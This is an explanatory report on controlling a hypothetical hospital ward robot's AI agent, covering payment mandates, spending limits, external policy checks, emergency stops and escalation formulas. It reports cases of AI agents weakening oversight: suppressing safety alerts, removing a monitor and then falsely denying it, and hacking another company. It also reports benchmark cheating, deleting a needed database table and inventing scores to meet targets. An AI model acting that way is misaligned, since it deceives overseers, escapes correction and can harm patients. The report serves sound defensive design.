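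An agent can also negotiate a bad deal without its owner noticing. In April 2026, Anthropic ran a marketplace in which Claude models negotiated 186 real sales for 69 employees. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that results differed markedly between four parallel versions of the market, and that participants couldn't tell. A buyer would need an independent reference price to know whether its agent had negotiated a good deal.

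### Signed payment mandates

When an agent pays an outside company, that company also needs to know what the agent may buy. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the buyer signs a machine-readable permission called a mandate. Google developed AP2, which has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to FARIGATE, the documentation for a tool that verifies agent payments. Version 0.2 replaced the intent, cart and payment mandates described in earlier coverage.

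A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each can be open, which means that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which means that it refers to one exact order. If the buyer is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. Otherwise the process could work as follows for the hypothetical ward robot:

1. A hospital buyer signs two open mandates on a screen that no AI model controls. They allow up to 20 boxes of nitrile gloves from the usual supplier, for at most $200, and expire that evening. They also name the robot's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them.
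2. The robot puts together an order for 15 boxes at $165, and the supplier signs it.
3. The robot signs closed mandates for that order.
4. The supplier checks the goods against the buyer's limits. The company that holds the hospital's payment details checks the payment mandate before it releases a credential for paying.
5. The supplier's payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order.

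These checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, even at a company that uses AI agents for everything else. The mandates contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the order, so the checks fail if the price changes after signing. If there is a dispute, the signed mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw.

The scheme doesn't check whether the buyer set sensible limits. If the buyer meant sterile gloves but signed for any gloves, non-sterile ones will pass every check. AP2 doesn't specify how an agent should turn a request into a mandate, how to settle a dispute or how one agent may pass a mandate to another. A valid signature also can't prevent the supplier from sending faulty goods.

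The protocol also forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that it can't use one permission for several orders. The shopping agent itself must follow this rule, but the same document treats that agent as a potential attacker. The hospital should therefore ask its payment provider to refuse repeated use as well. If the buyer signs 50 separate mandates for $200 each, the robot can still spend $10,000 without breaking any of them.

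### Spending limits for the ward robot

A cap on each order does not limit total spending. Suppose a hospital lets a robot reorder gloves and dressings without human approval as long as no order exceeds $200. Fifty $200 orders a day would come to $10,000, or $300,000 over 30 days. The hospital may have to pay because an electronic agent's orders can be legally binding.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes controls for agents that combine a payment cap with a reserve, an allowance for risk that shrinks as the agent takes riskier actions. A payment above the cap becomes a draft for a person to approve. The cap stays fixed however much of the reserve is left, so that a large allowance can't make a large payment count as a small one. But payments under the cap use none of the reserve, so the reserve wouldn't limit the 50 orders. (Chen cites a companion paper on a "no-splitting property",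 and a hospital would want to test whether it covers these small payments.)

Chen also requires human approval for any action that binds an outside party, such as a commitment to a vendor, regardless of its value. Taken literally, this rule would cover every glove order. To avoid that, a person at the hospital could sign a yearly agreement with the supplier that fixes prices and allows the return of unopened boxes. The robot would then order under a commitment that a person had already made.

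The table adds four rules to the cap. All the figures are invented. An order that breaks a rule goes to the ward manager.

| Hypothetical rule | What it prevents | A legitimate order it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per order | A single expensive mistake | A $240 pack of dressings that would replace two $130 packs |
| $500 per day for the ward, across all robots | Fifty orders of $200 | The third order in a stomach-virus outbreak, after $180 of gloves and $170 of aprons, when the ward needs $190 of wipes |
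| $1,200 per supplier in any seven days | Steady payments to a fraudulent or overcharging supplier | Extra stock before the supplier closes for a holiday |
| Orders for the same kind of item within 48 hours count as one order | Splitting a large purchase to stay under the cap | $110 of small gloves for temporary staff, a day after $120 of medium gloves |
| No more than six weeks' stock, including goods on order | Thousands of gloves that nobody needs | A large order before the winter flu season |

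The rule on split orders matters most after a refusal. If the robot can't place a $600 order for dressings, it might place three for $200 each. The daily total would stop only the third, while the rule on split orders would stop the second. Chen tested three models on a live database and found that they differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal, so a new model could propose more orders for the same rules to check. The robot might also split an order only because the supplier's website limits the quantity, but the effect on the budget would be the same.

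The daily total might leave the ward without wipes overnight during an outbreak, while the $200 cap alone would let it get them without waiting. The manager could raise the total to $1,500 for five days when an outbreak begins, after which the old limit would return automatically. Even the normal total allows $15,000 in a 30-day month, so the ward would also need a monthly budget closer to what it actually spends.

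### When a purchase affects care

Even if the hospital sets all these figures well, the robot could still buy something dangerous. Suppose the usual nitrile gloves run out and the robot finds latex ones for $40 less. The order is within every spending limit, but a patient with a severe latex allergy could have a life-threatening reaction.

The price per item can also be a poor guide to total cost. Suppose that a dressing costs $6 and stays on for three days, while a substitute costs $4 and needs changing every day. Over three days, the substitute costs $12 and a nurse has to change it three times. Each removal may also tear fragile skin.

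Postponing transport raises the same problem. Moving a patient's ride home from Friday to Monday might save $50 because two patients can share a vehicle. But the patient would spend three more nights in hospital, with a further risk of infection, and another patient would wait for the bed. An agent that has to reduce transport costs would still record the delay as a success, because the transport budget would show the saving but not the harm.

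*Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (Kenh14, 2026) reports that Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food for the Stockholm café to cut waste. The café threw away less food, but customers who came for lunch found almost nothing to eat and left. Similarly, a rarely used dressing on a hospital ward can look like waste, but a patient may need one overnight.

If a decision changes what a patient receives, or when, the responsible clinician should make it, even if only a few dollars are involved. Clinicians can make some of these decisions in advance. A wound-care nurse could list interchangeable dressings and the patients who must not have them, and the robot could then buy the cheapest suitable one from an approved supplier. For each journey home, a nurse could record the earliest and latest acceptable times, and the robot could reschedule the ride within that window. The robot would have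 to ask about anything outside the list or the window.

The list would need an expiry date, because a manufacturer can change a dressing's adhesive without renaming the dressing. The time window would end whenever the patient's condition or home arrangements changed.

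## Enforcing the limits outside the AI model

The hypothetical hospital now has written limits on what its ward robot may carry, touch and buy. The simplest way to apply them is to put them in the prompt, the written instructions given to the robot's AI model. This makes the model more likely to stay within the limits but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the robot's account can cancel transport and the model produces a cancellation, the booking system will carry it out, even if the prompt forbids it.

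### Why an instruction is not a limit

Models sometimes apply instructions in ways nobody intended. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, both from routine coding work inside the company. One agent was told not to send messages on Slack, an office messaging service, and took this as a reason to suppress automatic safety alerts too. Another removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, and later wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI said that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them, and the company has no satisfying explanation for this.

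The hypothetical ward robot could make a similar mistake. If a nurse told it not to disturb anyone on ward 5 overnight, it might also stop reporting that a drawer of medicines had gone missing there.

OpenAI's response relies on checks outside the agent doing the work. The company has updated a separate reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any category of work that lacks an adequate safety case for its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating. In a much more serious incident earlier in the year, its models hacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing them to, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

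Instructions can also lose their effect during a long job. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained them to do better. If a ward robot works from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., an instruction a nurse gives it in the morning could lose its effect by evening.

How often an agent breaks the rules also depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker that includes a test of whether agents cheat by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, cheating rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. It scored 11% on CheatBench, the lowest rate on that benchmark from the nonprofit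 Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Because the rates depend on the test, neither figure predicts what would happen on a hospital ward.

According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that even a low cheating rate matters because agents get many chances to cheat in ordinary work. If the ward robot had ten such chances a day (an invented number), it would cheat about once every 12 days at a rate of 0.8%, and about once every two and a half days at 4.1%.

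### One delivery from proposal to log

The alternative is to let the model propose actions and have other programs decide whether to allow them. Suppose the robot's model proposes taking drawer 12, which holds routine tablets, from the pharmacy to ward 5. The proposal is a short structured message that names the action, the drawer and the destination.

The model can't carry out the proposal itself because it has no credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let software use other systems). Chen designs an agent's access to databases and payments this way. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which a gateway program holds all the credentials and gives the agent only permissions tied to its current task. The agent has no command for anything that the task's declaration leaves out. During a delivery, the ward robot would have no command for emailing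 a supplier, so a misread instruction couldn't make it send an email. The paper is an architecture proposal, and a hospital would have to get its older systems to work with such a gateway.

The gateway passes the proposal to the policy check, a program outside the AI model that allows, blocks or escalates each proposed action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order, in which the program first applies the rules that deny actions, then applies the rules that allow them, and sends whatever remains to a person.

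The order of the checks matters because one action can match both a permission and a prohibition. The hypothetical hospital allows deliveries to ward 5 but bars the robot from isolation rooms, including one in ward 5. If the program checked permissions first, it would approve a delivery to that room. Huang and Zhou add that the rules can be so coarse that they block safe actions, or so detailed that they become a burden to maintain.

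The program that checks proposals against policy should look up facts itself rather than rely on the model's proposal. Even if the proposal describes the order for drawer 12 as active, the program reads the pharmacy's record. It also needs a fixed way to handle unclear proposals. Chen doesn't let the program ask the model to clarify, since the answer could vary between runs. Instead, the program lists up to five plausible interpretations and assumes the riskiest. If the ward robot proposed a delivery to "5", which could mean ward 5 or isolation room 5, the program would assume the isolation room.

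If the policy check allows the delivery, the gateway issues a permission for that one action. In Chen's design, a permission expires, and it also becomes invalid if the records behind the decision change. So if the pharmacy cancels the order while the robot is waiting for a lift, the robot has to go through the check again.

The policy check can approve a trip, but it can't account for a child who then runs into the corridor. A safety controller, a separate computer with its own sensors, handles such events by limiting the robot's movement many times a second. If the model requests 2 metres per second, the controller holds the robot to the hospital's limit of 0.8. The controller that stopped the arm in the rabbit surgery study had this kind of control over movement. The AI model should not be able to change the controller's settings, and the controller should keep working if the AI software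 crashes.

The gateway then opens the doors and calls the lifts, and a nurse on ward 5 unlocks the drawer with a badge. Zhao and colleagues propose logging each request with the caller's identity, the permission used, a fingerprint of the input and output, the rules version and the decision. The gateway should write this log and the model should be unable to edit it, because a model's own account can be false, as it was when OpenAI's agent denied removing the monitor. The log should also include refusals, because twenty refused deliveries to the same room may mean that someone has moved a patient and forgotten to update the map.

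The hospital also has to decide what happens when the policy check fails. In most cases, the safe choice is to start no new actions until the check works again. But the robot's call to the emergency team should use a separate connection, or a software crash could block the call when a patient stops breathing.

### Replacing a blocked action with a safer one

A plain refusal can leave useful work undone. Chen's program often replaces a blocked action with a weaker one that records what the agent tried to do. It sorts actions into seven classes. Three of them, reading data, adding new records and making small payments, go ahead unchanged, and each of the other four has a fixed substitute. The table gives a hypothetical ward example for each.

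| Class of action | Substitute | Hypothetical ward example |
|---|---|---|
| Change existing data in a way that staff can reverse | Dry run: show the change without making it | The robot displays a new pick-up time next to the old one, and the booking stays as it was |
| Destroy data | Record the proposal | The robot's request to delete an old stock list goes in the log, and the list remains |
| Make a large payment | Draft for human approval | A $240 order for dressings waits for the ward manager |
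| Bind an outside party | Escalate to a person and pause | The purchasing office decides whether to accept a new supplier's terms |

The hospital sets the substitutes in advance, so the model can't change them. But a draft is only useful if someone reads it in time. If a draft order for dressings arrives on Friday evening and the ward manager isn't back until Monday, the ward may run out over the weekend. Each kind of draft therefore needs a named reviewer and a deadline for review.

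None of Chen's substitutes involves movement. If the policy check blocked the ward robot from turning a patient alone, the robot could call a nurse and wait by the bed. If a nurse has to approve the turn, the robot might do the equivalent of a dry run by showing an animation on its screen of where its arms would go.

### How Chen tested the substitutes

Chen's program makes a cautiously high estimate of the loss each action could add. If the estimate fits within the remaining reserve, the shrinking risk allowance described earlier for purchases, the program allows the action and deducts the full estimate, even if no loss follows. Otherwise, it uses a substitute for the action.

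In theory, the total loss stays within the total deducted throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the estimate for each action s is high enough with probability at least 1 − αₛ and the αₛ add up to no more than α. But if a run has 100 actions and α is 5%, an equal split lets each estimate be too low only once in 2,000 times, and few hospitals would have enough data to confirm that.

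One of Chen's tests simulated customer service in five situations, such as a routine refund and a refund request flagged for fraud. The simulation counted refusing a legitimate customer as a loss, because otherwise a program that blocked everything would look perfect. In the table, "authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that went ahead, with riskier actions given more weight.

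| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Reserve of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A reserve of 700 released slightly more authority than the fixed cap and roughly halved the loss. The low losses at small reserves suggest that refusals added little to the loss in this simulation. They may do more harm on a ward, where a refused action can leave a patient waiting.

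Chen's live-database test of three AI models used two tasks. In one, the agent had to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and in the other it had to clear out old rows. Each model did each task under five settings, with five repeats, which makes 150 runs. With a reserve of 500, the program prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs, $1,350 each time for the table and $700 for the rows. (One of the 30 had a failed call to the model, so the program may not deserve the credit for that run.)

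That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a reserve of 500 was too small to allow either harmful action. In both tasks, the tempting action was also the wrong one, so the test can't measure how many good actions the program would have blocked. With a reserve of 6,500, the two GPT models deleted the needed table every time. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed deleting it in only two of five runs, and deleted it both times.

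In another test, Chen replayed 360 recorded runs with different reserves. With a reserve of 6,250, no run carried out a destructive action, and with 6,500, just over half did. A larger reserve allows more deletions, but the program can't distinguish correct deletions from mistaken ones. A fixed rule requiring a person to approve the ward robot's irreversible actions would be safer than a limit that depends on the reserve.

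The action that the program substitutes for a refused one also affects how much work reaches staff. When Chen set the program to escalate serious refusals, the models caused between 1.8 and 3 escalations per run on the table task. They caused none on the row task, where the program replaced refused changes with dry runs. All these tests involved software, and none assigned a cost to injuries.

### What other evaluations found

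*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested agents in situations designed to provoke policy violations. Claude Sonnet 5 broke the policy in over 98% of these episodes when it hadn't seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. Adding a separate guard trained to judge each proposed action cut the remaining violations by a little under half, to about 8% of episodes. That rate is still too high if the action is handing over an opioid.

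A guard of this kind makes its own errors of judgement, unlike a fixed rule that compares two barcodes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) evaluated fixed rules combined with human approval, among other defences. The agents completed between 93.3% and 100% of legitimate tasks, so at worst about one task in 15 failed. Under one type of attack, the harm score ranged from 0.26 to 10 depending on the defence. People handled 0.3 to 0.6 escalations per task. At those rates, the ward robot would send staff 30 to 60 requests a day if it had 100 daily tasks.

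The paper also reports a simpler simulation, in which fixed rules limited the harm even when the AI model was fully compromised, and adding AI-based filters didn't improve the worst case. The remaining harm was harm that the rules permitted. The two simulations share design assumptions, so their agreement is only a check on consistency. The paper concludes that human approval should come after the fixed rules and shouldn't replace them.

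*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking a forbidden change can help an agent finish its task correctly. Suppose the ward robot rebooks a patient's ride and accidentally removes the note that the patient uses a wheelchair. If the booking system accepts the change, nobody notices until the wrong vehicle arrives. A rule that blocks the change would give the robot an error message and a chance to try again. The paper limits this claim to cases where a program can tell from the records whether an action breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise have allowed the action, and agents actually make the mistake.

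Rules can also stop legitimate work when their author doesn't know how the work is done. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes a policy for each task. These policies often kept the agent from finishing because the program writing them had no access to the real data and made wrong assumptions about the workflow, or left out a tool the agent needed for reading. Yet the detailed rules sometimes permitted more than a simple list of allowed tools. An author who must allow all emails or none will often choose none, while a more detailed rule can allow emails to one address. Before switching on a new rule, the hypothetical hospital could check how many of last month's correct deliveries it would have blocked.

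*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a safety system tested in simulation and on real robots. A protected language model turns general safety rules into precise constraints for the robot's surroundings. A conventional algorithm then checks the robot's plan against those constraints and changes it as little as possible to satisfy them. Under deliberate attacks, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, with no reported loss of performance on safe plans.

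That is a large reduction, but the algorithm can enforce only the constraints it receives. If the language model leaves out a drip stand, the algorithm may approve a path through it. The results also concern robots' plans, not how hard a robot may safely press on a frail patient.

Checks on single actions can miss a harmful series, as in the example of the patient on warfarin. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole run and can pause it. But OpenAI warns developers that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and tells them to keep human approval for consequential actions. (Some companies let an AI classifier stand in for the human approver, which has problems of its own.)

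### Holding and undoing

The best length for a hold depends on when the action has to take effect, so the ten minutes used for the hypothetical robot's transport cancellations won't suit every action. If the glove supplier processes orders at 4 p.m., the gateway can hold every order until 3:45 without affecting the ward. But if an ambulance is due at 2 p.m., a cancellation at 1:55 can't wait ten minutes, so a person should decide immediately.

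A hold works only if someone sees the pending action. The nurse in charge could get a message with a button to cancel it. The gateway should also repeat the policy check before releasing the action, since a patient who was ready to go home at noon may have a fever by one o'clock.

Undoing a task with several steps takes planning. Huang and Zhou adapt a method from distributed computing that pairs each step with another that compensates for it. Suppose the ward robot books a patient's ride home, fetches the medicines and messages the family, and the ride then falls through. The robot works backwards, sending the family a correction and then returning the medicines to the pharmacy. But the family may already have left work to meet the patient, and the correction can't undo that. The robot would have done better to message them last, after the transport company had confirmed the ride.

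The robot also needs permission to make these corrections. If the hospital suspends the robot's right to cancel transport as well as its right to book it, a wrong booking stays in the system until a person finds it.

### Stopping a robot that is holding someone

Staff can stop a software agent by revoking its credentials at the gateway. The model may keep producing proposals, but they will have no effect. Staff still have to cancel any orders that have already reached a supplier and take over the agent's unfinished tasks.

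A moving machine is harder to stop safely. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Either is usually fine for a robot driving along an empty corridor, but staff must be able to push the robot away if it stops in front of a fire door.

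Suppose the ward robot is steadying a patient on their side when a nurse presses the emergency stop. If the arms go limp without power, the patient may roll off the bed. Brakes that lock the arms would hold the patient up but could leave them stuck mid-turn with a pad pressing on their ribs. EU machinery law requires an emergency stop to avoid creating additional risks, and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary. The robot should therefore lower the patient slowly onto the mattress, confirm that the bed is carrying their weight, and only then cut power to its arms.

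Lowering the patient can also go wrong, for example if the nurse's hand is underneath. The safety controller would have to limit the downward force and pause when it met resistance, and the nurse would need a control that holds the arms still. The AI model should play no part in this, since a fault in the model may be the reason someone pressed the button.

The robot must also be safe if its battery runs out. Electric patient hoists commonly have a manual way to lower the person after a power failure. The ward robot would need something similar, such as brakes that hold the arms when power is lost and a lever that releases the brakes gradually. Staff should practise lowering a weighted dummy this way. After any emergency stop, the robot should stay still until a person has checked the patient and reset the robot.

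### Training the model to fail honestly

Enforcement outside the model can't catch every violation, so some limits depend on the model's own behaviour. Suppose the hypothetical robot must enter pain scores for 20 patients by 8 p.m. and one of them is asleep. It could copy that patient's score from the afternoon. The policy check would accept the entry because the score is in the normal range and the robot has permission to enter scores, but the entry would be false.

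In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. Under the draft, a model should fail a task if completing it would break one of the code's rules, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that the models must accept interruption and shutdown, use only the access a task requires, and stop working when their authorisation expires. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet trained any models on it and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

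A code used in training is still an instruction, so it can't replace the policy check or the safety controller. But it could make false pain scores less common, and staff can fix a failure if the model reports it. For example, a nurse who sees a blank next to the sleeping patient's name can go back at nine and ask the patient.

The hospital can easily undermine this through its own targets. If the ward manager judges the robot by the percentage of scores it enters on time, the model can raise its result from 95% to 100% by inventing the last score instead of leaving it blank.

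## Deciding when the robot must ask

The hypothetical hospital used judgement to decide whether the robot should act alone or ask first for each kind of action. It can also calculate whether a question is worth a nurse's time, and let the robot's uncertainty trigger an escalation when a routine action looks risky.

### What asking costs and saves

Suppose an action has a chance p of being wrong, and a wrong action costs H. If the robot acts alone, the expected loss is pH. If it asks, the hospital pays for the reviewer's time, c, and for the delay, d, on every request. The reviewer catches a share r of the wrong actions, so the errors that get through still cost p(1 − r)H on average. Asking is cheaper when

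c + d + p(1 − r)H < pH,

which simplifies to

prH > c + d.

The left side is the harm the review prevents, and the right side is its cost. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical cases. In all three, d is zero and c is $2, because each review takes two minutes of a nurse's time at $60 an hour.

| Hypothetical case | p | H | r | Harm prevented (prH) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
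| Glove order | 0.02 | $60 | 0.7 | $0.84 | Act |
| Medicine handover, careful reviewer | 0.001 | $10,000 | 0.7 | $7 | Ask |
| Medicine handover, reviewer who barely looks | 0.001 | $10,000 | 0.1 | $1 | Improve the review or narrow the limit |

A glove order is 20 times as likely to be wrong as a handover, but the nurse does more good by checking handovers because a handover mistake is much more harmful.

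Applied literally, the formula would let the robot hand over medicines alone in the third case, because a $2 review prevents only $1 of harm. But the medicine is as dangerous as before, and the formula compares acting alone only with the hospital's current careless review, not with the careful one it could have. Counting errors and the nurse's time, each handover costs $10 on average if the robot acts alone, $11 with the careless review and $5 with the careful one.

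If the hospital can't improve the review, it can restrict what the robot may hand over. For example, it could let the robot hand over only low-risk drugs, and only when the barcodes on the wristband and the cup match. If that cut p to 0.0001 and H to $500, the expected loss would be five cents a handover. A nurse would hand over all other doses.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule by assuming that the reviewer catches every error and that waiting causes no loss. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/H, where c is the loss from an escalation and H is the loss from a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 75%.

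*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a fallible reviewer, in this case a stronger AI model that takes over the task. If we ignore the cost of the remaining steps, the weaker model should escalate when its chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of failure. With invented values of q = 90%, γ = $5 and L = $100, the threshold is 85%. A model with an 88% chance should carry on, because spending $5 to escalate would reduce the expected cost of failure by only $2.

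### What the formula leaves out

If a reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of correct actions and each wrong refusal costs W, the cost of asking rises by (1 − p)fW, where p is the probability that an action is wrong. Suppose a wrong refusal leads to a missed dose, which costs $300. If the careful reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of correct handovers, asking costs about $5 in total and prevents $7 of harm. At 2%, asking costs about $8, more than the harm it prevents.

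The formula also works badly for rare catastrophes. In the handover example with the careful reviewer, asking is worthwhile unless p is below about 1 in 3,500. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is that low, the hospital would need about 10,500 handovers without an error. A fatal mix-up that happens once in a million handovers would probably not appear in such a trial. The formula also treats each action separately, so it does not account for a software fault that repeats the same mistake on every ward in one night.

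The person who sets H, the dollar value of the harm, can also change whether the robot must ask. If a manager values a medicine error at $2,500 instead of $10,000, the review prevents only $1.75 of expected harm, less than the nurse's time costs, and the robot may act. Some harms, such as a preventable death, shouldn't be weighed against two minutes of a nurse's time. The hospital should therefore first exclude the actions it absolutely prohibits and the decisions the law reserves for people, and use the formula only for the rest.

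A patient may not want a robot's arms around them, however safe the robot is. Asking for consent is meant to respect the patient's choice, not to catch errors, so it is still needed when p is low.

### Estimating the chance of error

The simplest estimate of p comes from past records. If 20 of the last 1,000 glove orders were wrong, p is about 0.02. But this average can't show which of today's orders need checking. For that, the hospital needs a separate estimate for each action, and the obvious source is the AI model's stated confidence.

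Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the actions given 90% confidence are right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks. They had each model review finished work by an agent built on the same model and estimate the chance that the work was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
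|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its benchmarks. These models are no longer the newest, and a model that succeeds more often will look less overconfident even if its confidence estimates stay the same.

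A hospital can correct overconfidence on average by comparing past confidence estimates with results and rescaling the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2 Codex, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't help tell failures from successes. Given one success and one failure, the model rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the ward robot reported 98% confidence in every glove order and got 2% wrong, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a nurse still wouldn't know which orders to check.

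Asking several models may not help either. For 87% of tasks, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs helped more, reducing the share of failed tasks that received at least 70% confidence from 72% to 45%.

Other signals can be more informative than the model's own statement. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple program on confidence signals from an agent's whole run and got better estimates across eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared such methods with ones that read the model's internal activity, and an internal method gave the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and task. But a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't see that activity.

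In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state its confidence at each step and rewarded it when that confidence matched the final outcome. In a simulated household, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A ward robot trained this way might flag transport bookings to remote addresses as risky but fail to detect that it had just mistyped an address.

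The agent in that study reported its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. That scale is too coarse to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, a difference that matters for medicines. The hypothetical hospital could use stated confidence to decide which glove orders to check, but it should require approval for every handover, whatever confidence the agent reports.

### Leaving the decision to the model

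Even with a good estimate of p, a model may not ask at the right time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in that kind of case, then asked whether the model would act on its own prediction or escalate.

All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they escalated half the time varied widely. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, little better than a coin toss, and about 91% for GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its estimated threshold was above 100%. Size and model family didn't predict the threshold. If a hospital replaces its robot's model, the robot could therefore ask far more or far fewer questions, even if its instructions stay the same.

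The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 62%. With extended reasoning, it reached 79%, and GPT-5-mini reached 87%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B was almost always right, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

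The calculation is simple, so the policy check can do it. The hospital would store H, r, c and d for each kind of action, and an ordinary program would compare prH with c + d. The model would at most estimate p, and the program could correct that estimate using past results.

A robot also has to notice when it is stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents faults they couldn't fix. Without a way to escalate, the agents often kept working long after they had enough evidence to stop. With an escalation tool, two GPT-5.6 models wasted between two and four actions, down from between 10 and 11. The Qwen3-Coder models largely ignored the tool. Encouraging escalation also made agents more likely to give up on faults they could have fixed. For the ward robot, a fixed rule may work better, such as calling a porter if a lift hasn't come after three requests.

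### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit the error rate even when a model's confidence is badly calibrated. It keeps a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to include the right answer with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask a person what to do. The basic procedure has six steps:

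1. Collect scenarios typical of the robot's work and record the right action in each. KnowNo used 400.
2. For each scenario, have a language model propose four actions, add a fifth option for anything not listed, and give each option a probability.
3. Subtract the probability of the right action from 1. A high score means that the model gave the right action little support.
4. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off, q. For an 85% target and 400 scenarios, q is the 341st-lowest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
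5. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If exactly one option remains, let the robot act. Otherwise, have it ask a person.

The method works because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its score has at least a 341 in 401 chance (just over 85%) of being at or below the cut-off. If it is, the right action is among the remaining options, and either the robot takes it or a person picks it. KnowNo makes the cut-off slightly stricter in case the 400 scenarios happen to be unrepresentative.

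Suppose a nurse tells the ward robot to take dressings "to the side room", and there are two side rooms. The model assigns a probability of 55% to the first room, 38% to the second and 7% to everything else. If q is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%, so it keeps both rooms and asks which one. If the nurse says "the side room by the lift" and the model assigns 93% to the first room, the robot keeps only that room and goes there without asking.

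Tasks with several steps need more care because the risk of error grows with each step. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole task has about a 60% chance. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by its weakest step, so the target applies to the whole task.

In one experiment, a wheeled robot in an office kitchen handled ambiguous requests, such as putting "the bowl" in a microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. The robot used KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask for help, with a target success rate of 85%. It chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose the right plan in 62% of trials. With a simpler method, the robot matched KnowNo's success rate but asked for help in 81% of trials.

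But the KnowNo robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly, can carry out the action it chooses and gets a truthful answer from the person. On a ward, it wouldn't hold if the robot dropped a cup or a nurse tapped the first option without reading.

### When the guarantee stops holding

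The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so the robot can meet it while serving one group badly. Suppose 90% of patients speak English and the robot misunderstands 2% of their requests, but it misunderstands half the requests from the other 10%. Its overall error rate is 6.8%, which meets a 90% success target.

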